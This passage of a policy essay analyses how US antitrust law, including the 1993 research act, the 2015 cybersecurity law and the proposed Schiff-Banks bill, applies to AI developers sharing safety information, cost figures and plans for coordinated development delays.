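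Some requests need a more specific answer than the table suggests. If C can't tell whether it has enough engineers to maintain a classifier, A could say that the job takes fewer than ten people, but C doesn't need to know A's total safety headcount.

The test covers technical work and deliberately excludes reassurance, since almost every figure would pass if reassurance counted as safety work. If developer A wants to know that developer B isn't about to cut its chemical weapons screening, B's budget is useful to A because it reveals what B will do. An evaluator could provide some of that reassurance by announcing cuts without publishing amounts.

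Researchers will often believe they need every figure, so someone else should apply the test, ideally an antitrust lawyer advised by an engineer with no role in pricing. An exchange that passes would still be illegal if the companies then used the information to coordinate. Failing the test wouldn't by itself make an exchange illegal, but the companies would have a harder time explaining why they needed the figure.

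### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Felstead describes a 2025 joint evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies then published their findings.

The exercise fits the table well. Each company could find blind spots by seeing how its models behaved in tests it hadn't designed. Customers could already use the models and could read the findings, so the companies weren't giving each other private information about the market. Swapping budgets or headcounts probably wouldn't have improved the tests.

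Suppose OpenAI had found a weakness in one of Anthropic's models that OpenAI had already fixed in its own. Anthropic's engineers would have wanted to know how OpenAI fixed it and whether the fix made the model worse at other things. OpenAI could have answered by describing the training method and how much it changed an open model's score on a public test. Anthropic would not have needed to know how many people worked on the fix or what they would work on next year.

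Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, regards the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming and suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared attention from regulators. Testing a model before its release gives the developer time to fix it, but also shows a rival what the model can do and hints at when it will go on sale. The rival's testers need the model itself, so the developer can't limit what it reveals by giving a range, as it could with a cost figure.

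The companies could instead use an outside evaluator. B would give the evaluator its tests to run on A's unreleased model, and the evaluator would report the results only to A. A would benefit from B's methods without B learning anything about A's next product. B's testers couldn't follow up on surprising answers, so the evaluator would have to be skilled at testing.

### The Frontier Model Forum's caution

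Developers also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Felstead, the forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025 but has published very little about how the sharing works.

Its director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust law restricts even discussions of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his testimony that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The article lists information that could help, including suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns of behaviour and scrambled copies of prompts.

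A developer could use these details to recognise an attacker that another developer had already caught, and would learn almost nothing about the other's spending, so they pass the test easily. If lawyers are preventing the companies from sharing them, uncertainty about the law is probably stopping exchanges that courts would allow. But competitive pressure and personal rivalries could also limit cooperation, according to the article.

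### What the research act protects

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a 1984 law on joint research, distinguishes technical information from cost information. The act protects joint ventures that do research, test prototypes, or collect and exchange research information. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. Companies that notify the DOJ and FTC of their venture can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount.

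The act excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution unless the information is "reasonably required" for the venture. This is close to the test proposed above. If A and B set up a venture to halve a classifier's overhead, they have to measure that overhead, but they may be able to do so on an open model. They don't need each other's total safety budgets. Whether they need the overhead in A's live product is more debatable, because they might want to check that an improvement also works with real customers. A could report that the overhead fell by about half without giving the starting point.

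An exchange that falls outside the act loses the act's protection but isn't automatically illegal. A court would judge it under ordinary antitrust law.

Felstead expects that many safety projects could qualify, such as jointly designing attacks to find a model's weaknesses. But the protection applies to companies making or performing a contract, and a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw may not want to wait for one. The act also excludes agreements that restrict the distribution of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a coordinated pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and can be reviewed by the government.

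### What the 2015 cybersecurity law protects

Congress designed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to speed up information sharing. It exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another deal with a threat. A threat indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as a way past a security control. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping an attack. Both let the recipient protect itself, as a safeguard design does.

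A separate provision of the law withholds this protection from exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". One bank can tell another how to block an attack, but the law doesn't protect a conversation about how much either will spend on security next year.

The DOJ and FTC had already told companies in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress passed the exemption 20 months later because companies were still uncertain, according to Just Security. The article argues that the exemption made the rules far clearer, though it may not have changed very much about what was legal.

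It is unclear how much of AI safety the 2015 law covers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that developers could use it to share relevant research. A prompt that makes a model leak data closely resembles a software vulnerability, but a method for training a model not to deceive people is harder to describe as cybersecurity. Congress also wrote the law to expire in September 2025, let it lapse that autumn and then renewed it temporarily, so a developer would have to check that it was still in force.

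### The Schiff-Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would create a similar exemption for AI. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with building weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and models that people can no longer control. Customers mostly don't pay developers to reduce these risks, so the bill covers many of the safeguards that competition is likely to neglect. It probably wouldn't cover a tool that stops one customer from seeing another's files.

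The bill would protect two activities. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. They could also agree to postpone or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address the risk. A recipient would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. If A gave a design to B's safety researchers, for example, B would have to keep its pricing staff from using it. Even if the companies proved all this, the Attorney General could seek an injunction by showing that their conduct was likely to increase the listed risks overall, as it might if a shared classifier left every major model open to the same attack.

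The bill's information-sharing clause expressly does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information". Unlike the research act, the bill makes no exception for cost information that the companies reasonably need. Two developers trying to make a classifier cheaper therefore couldn't rely on the bill when comparing the classifier's running costs, even if the comparison was essential to the work. They would have to rely on the research act or ordinary antitrust law.

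The quarterly calls between A, B and C would have trouble qualifying even without this exclusion. The bill defines a purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the activity serves any other purpose. Companies that compare safety budgets to find waste have an ordinary business purpose as well as a security one.

### Costs and coordinated delays

The exclusion of price and cost information does not apply to the clause on coordinated delays. Suppose A, B and C notify the DOJ that they will hold back models that can break into computer networks until safeguards improve. They then tell one another what each month of delay will cost, so that they can agree on a length all three can afford.

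Developers could argue that the bill protects this exchange of costs, since its drafters attached the exclusion to the information-sharing clause but not to the delay clause. The drafters may have had a good reason, because a joint delay limits output by design and the full list of exclusions could have made the delay clause useless. But that clause mentions coordination and agreements, not exchanges of information, and courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A court could decide that any exchange of costs has to qualify under the information-sharing clause and is therefore subject to the exclusion.

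An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the companies a better argument because it expressly protected exchanges of "information or assistance" for coordinating delays. Representative Bob Latta proposed it in June. Like the later version, it applied the exclusion for price and cost information only to the other clause.

Under either version, developers might have more freedom to discuss costs when agreeing to slow down than when trying to make a safeguard cheaper. That seems backwards, because a cheaper safeguard is much easier to defend as a benefit to competition than a slowdown is.

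### Is a capability penalty cost information?

S. 5105 does not define cost information, and capability cost takes several forms. Computing overhead is almost certainly a cost, even when stated as a percentage, because the developer pays for the chips. A lower score on a science test involves no payment, and in ordinary language it describes the quality of the product. Researchers call it an alignment tax, but that metaphor shouldn't decide a legal question. Wrong refusals and slow answers also look more like quality than cost.

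The narrower reading fits the exclusion's words better, because Congress used longer lists in the research act and the cybersecurity law when it wanted to exclude more than prices and costs. A judge could still read the exclusion more broadly, since it appears beside price-fixing and market division, which suggests that its purpose is to stop companies from using safety talks to avoid competing. A model that loses 7 percent of its test score may sell for less, so a rival could use the score to predict a price.

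The narrower reading can produce odd results. It would exclude the overhead on an open model as cost information, even though a rival learns little from it, but might let A tell B how well A's next model will perform. The extra time A needs for safety testing isn't a price or a cost either, but it could reveal a launch date. The 2015 law's exclusion for future competitive planning would probably cover that date, but S. 5105 omits those words. The companies would still have to prove that they shared the date exclusively for security.

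Congress could fix much of this by defining cost information as what a company spends, or plans to spend, on developing or supplying its products. It could then add the research act's exception for reasonably required information and the cybersecurity law's exclusion of future plans. Under such a rule, developers could share measurements on open models but not budgets or launch dates.

### Where the bill stands

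The U.S. Senate bill has a House companion with the same name, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914. It had nine sponsors from both parties when Latta introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee that day.

Schiff and Banks also tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. Senate ordered their amendment to lie on the table, which put it on file without a vote. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. As of early December 2026, no such exemption appears to have become law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce theirs.

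### The argument over exemptions

Supporters of the bill argue that developers need more than guidance from the DOJ and FTC, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The Just Security article makes this case and adds that the agencies often take months to review a planned collaboration, which it considers too slow for an urgent flaw. The people who wrote it advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, which had drafted an earlier proposal.

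Felstead supports a narrow exemption but opposes a "general dispensation from antitrust law" for AI companies. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most joint testing and sharing of incident reports under existing law, but that a company's lawyers may still advise against them because defending a lawsuit is expensive.

Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that regulators should explain what safety cooperation current law permits. By September 2026, Amodei wanted permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development, while Altman thought OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to share a classifier.

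"Moat-digging" in that headline refers to the Trump administration's criticism that the companies are trying to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had expressed a similar concern on September 15, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He reasoned that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate, but he described this as his personal opinion. He may be more open to guidance than to an exemption, since he voted against withdrawing the agencies' collaboration guidelines in 2024.

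Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They still propose a way to structure safety talks, so they object to the exemption but not to every conversation between rivals.

Most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed an exemption. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law. Another wanted direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. But at least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

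Ferguson's suspicion is most persuasive about an agreement to slow down, because established developers could use one to avoid competing while regulation held back newcomers. It is a much weaker objection to sharing designs. A developer that gives a rival a better classifier improves the rival's product, and can help newcomers too if it publishes the design. Sharing only through the Frontier Model Forum would leave out SpaceXAI and every start-up, which would give critics a better reason to complain that established developers are shielding themselves from competition.

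Cost figures have hardly featured in this debate. The companies have mainly asked for permission to slow down, and the bill's supporters emphasise distillation and other security threats. Even the sponsors who want to protect safety cooperation excluded price and cost information from their information-sharing clause. New guidance from the DOJ and FTC could still help by explaining when joint safety work reasonably requires a cost figure, and whether a range would be enough.
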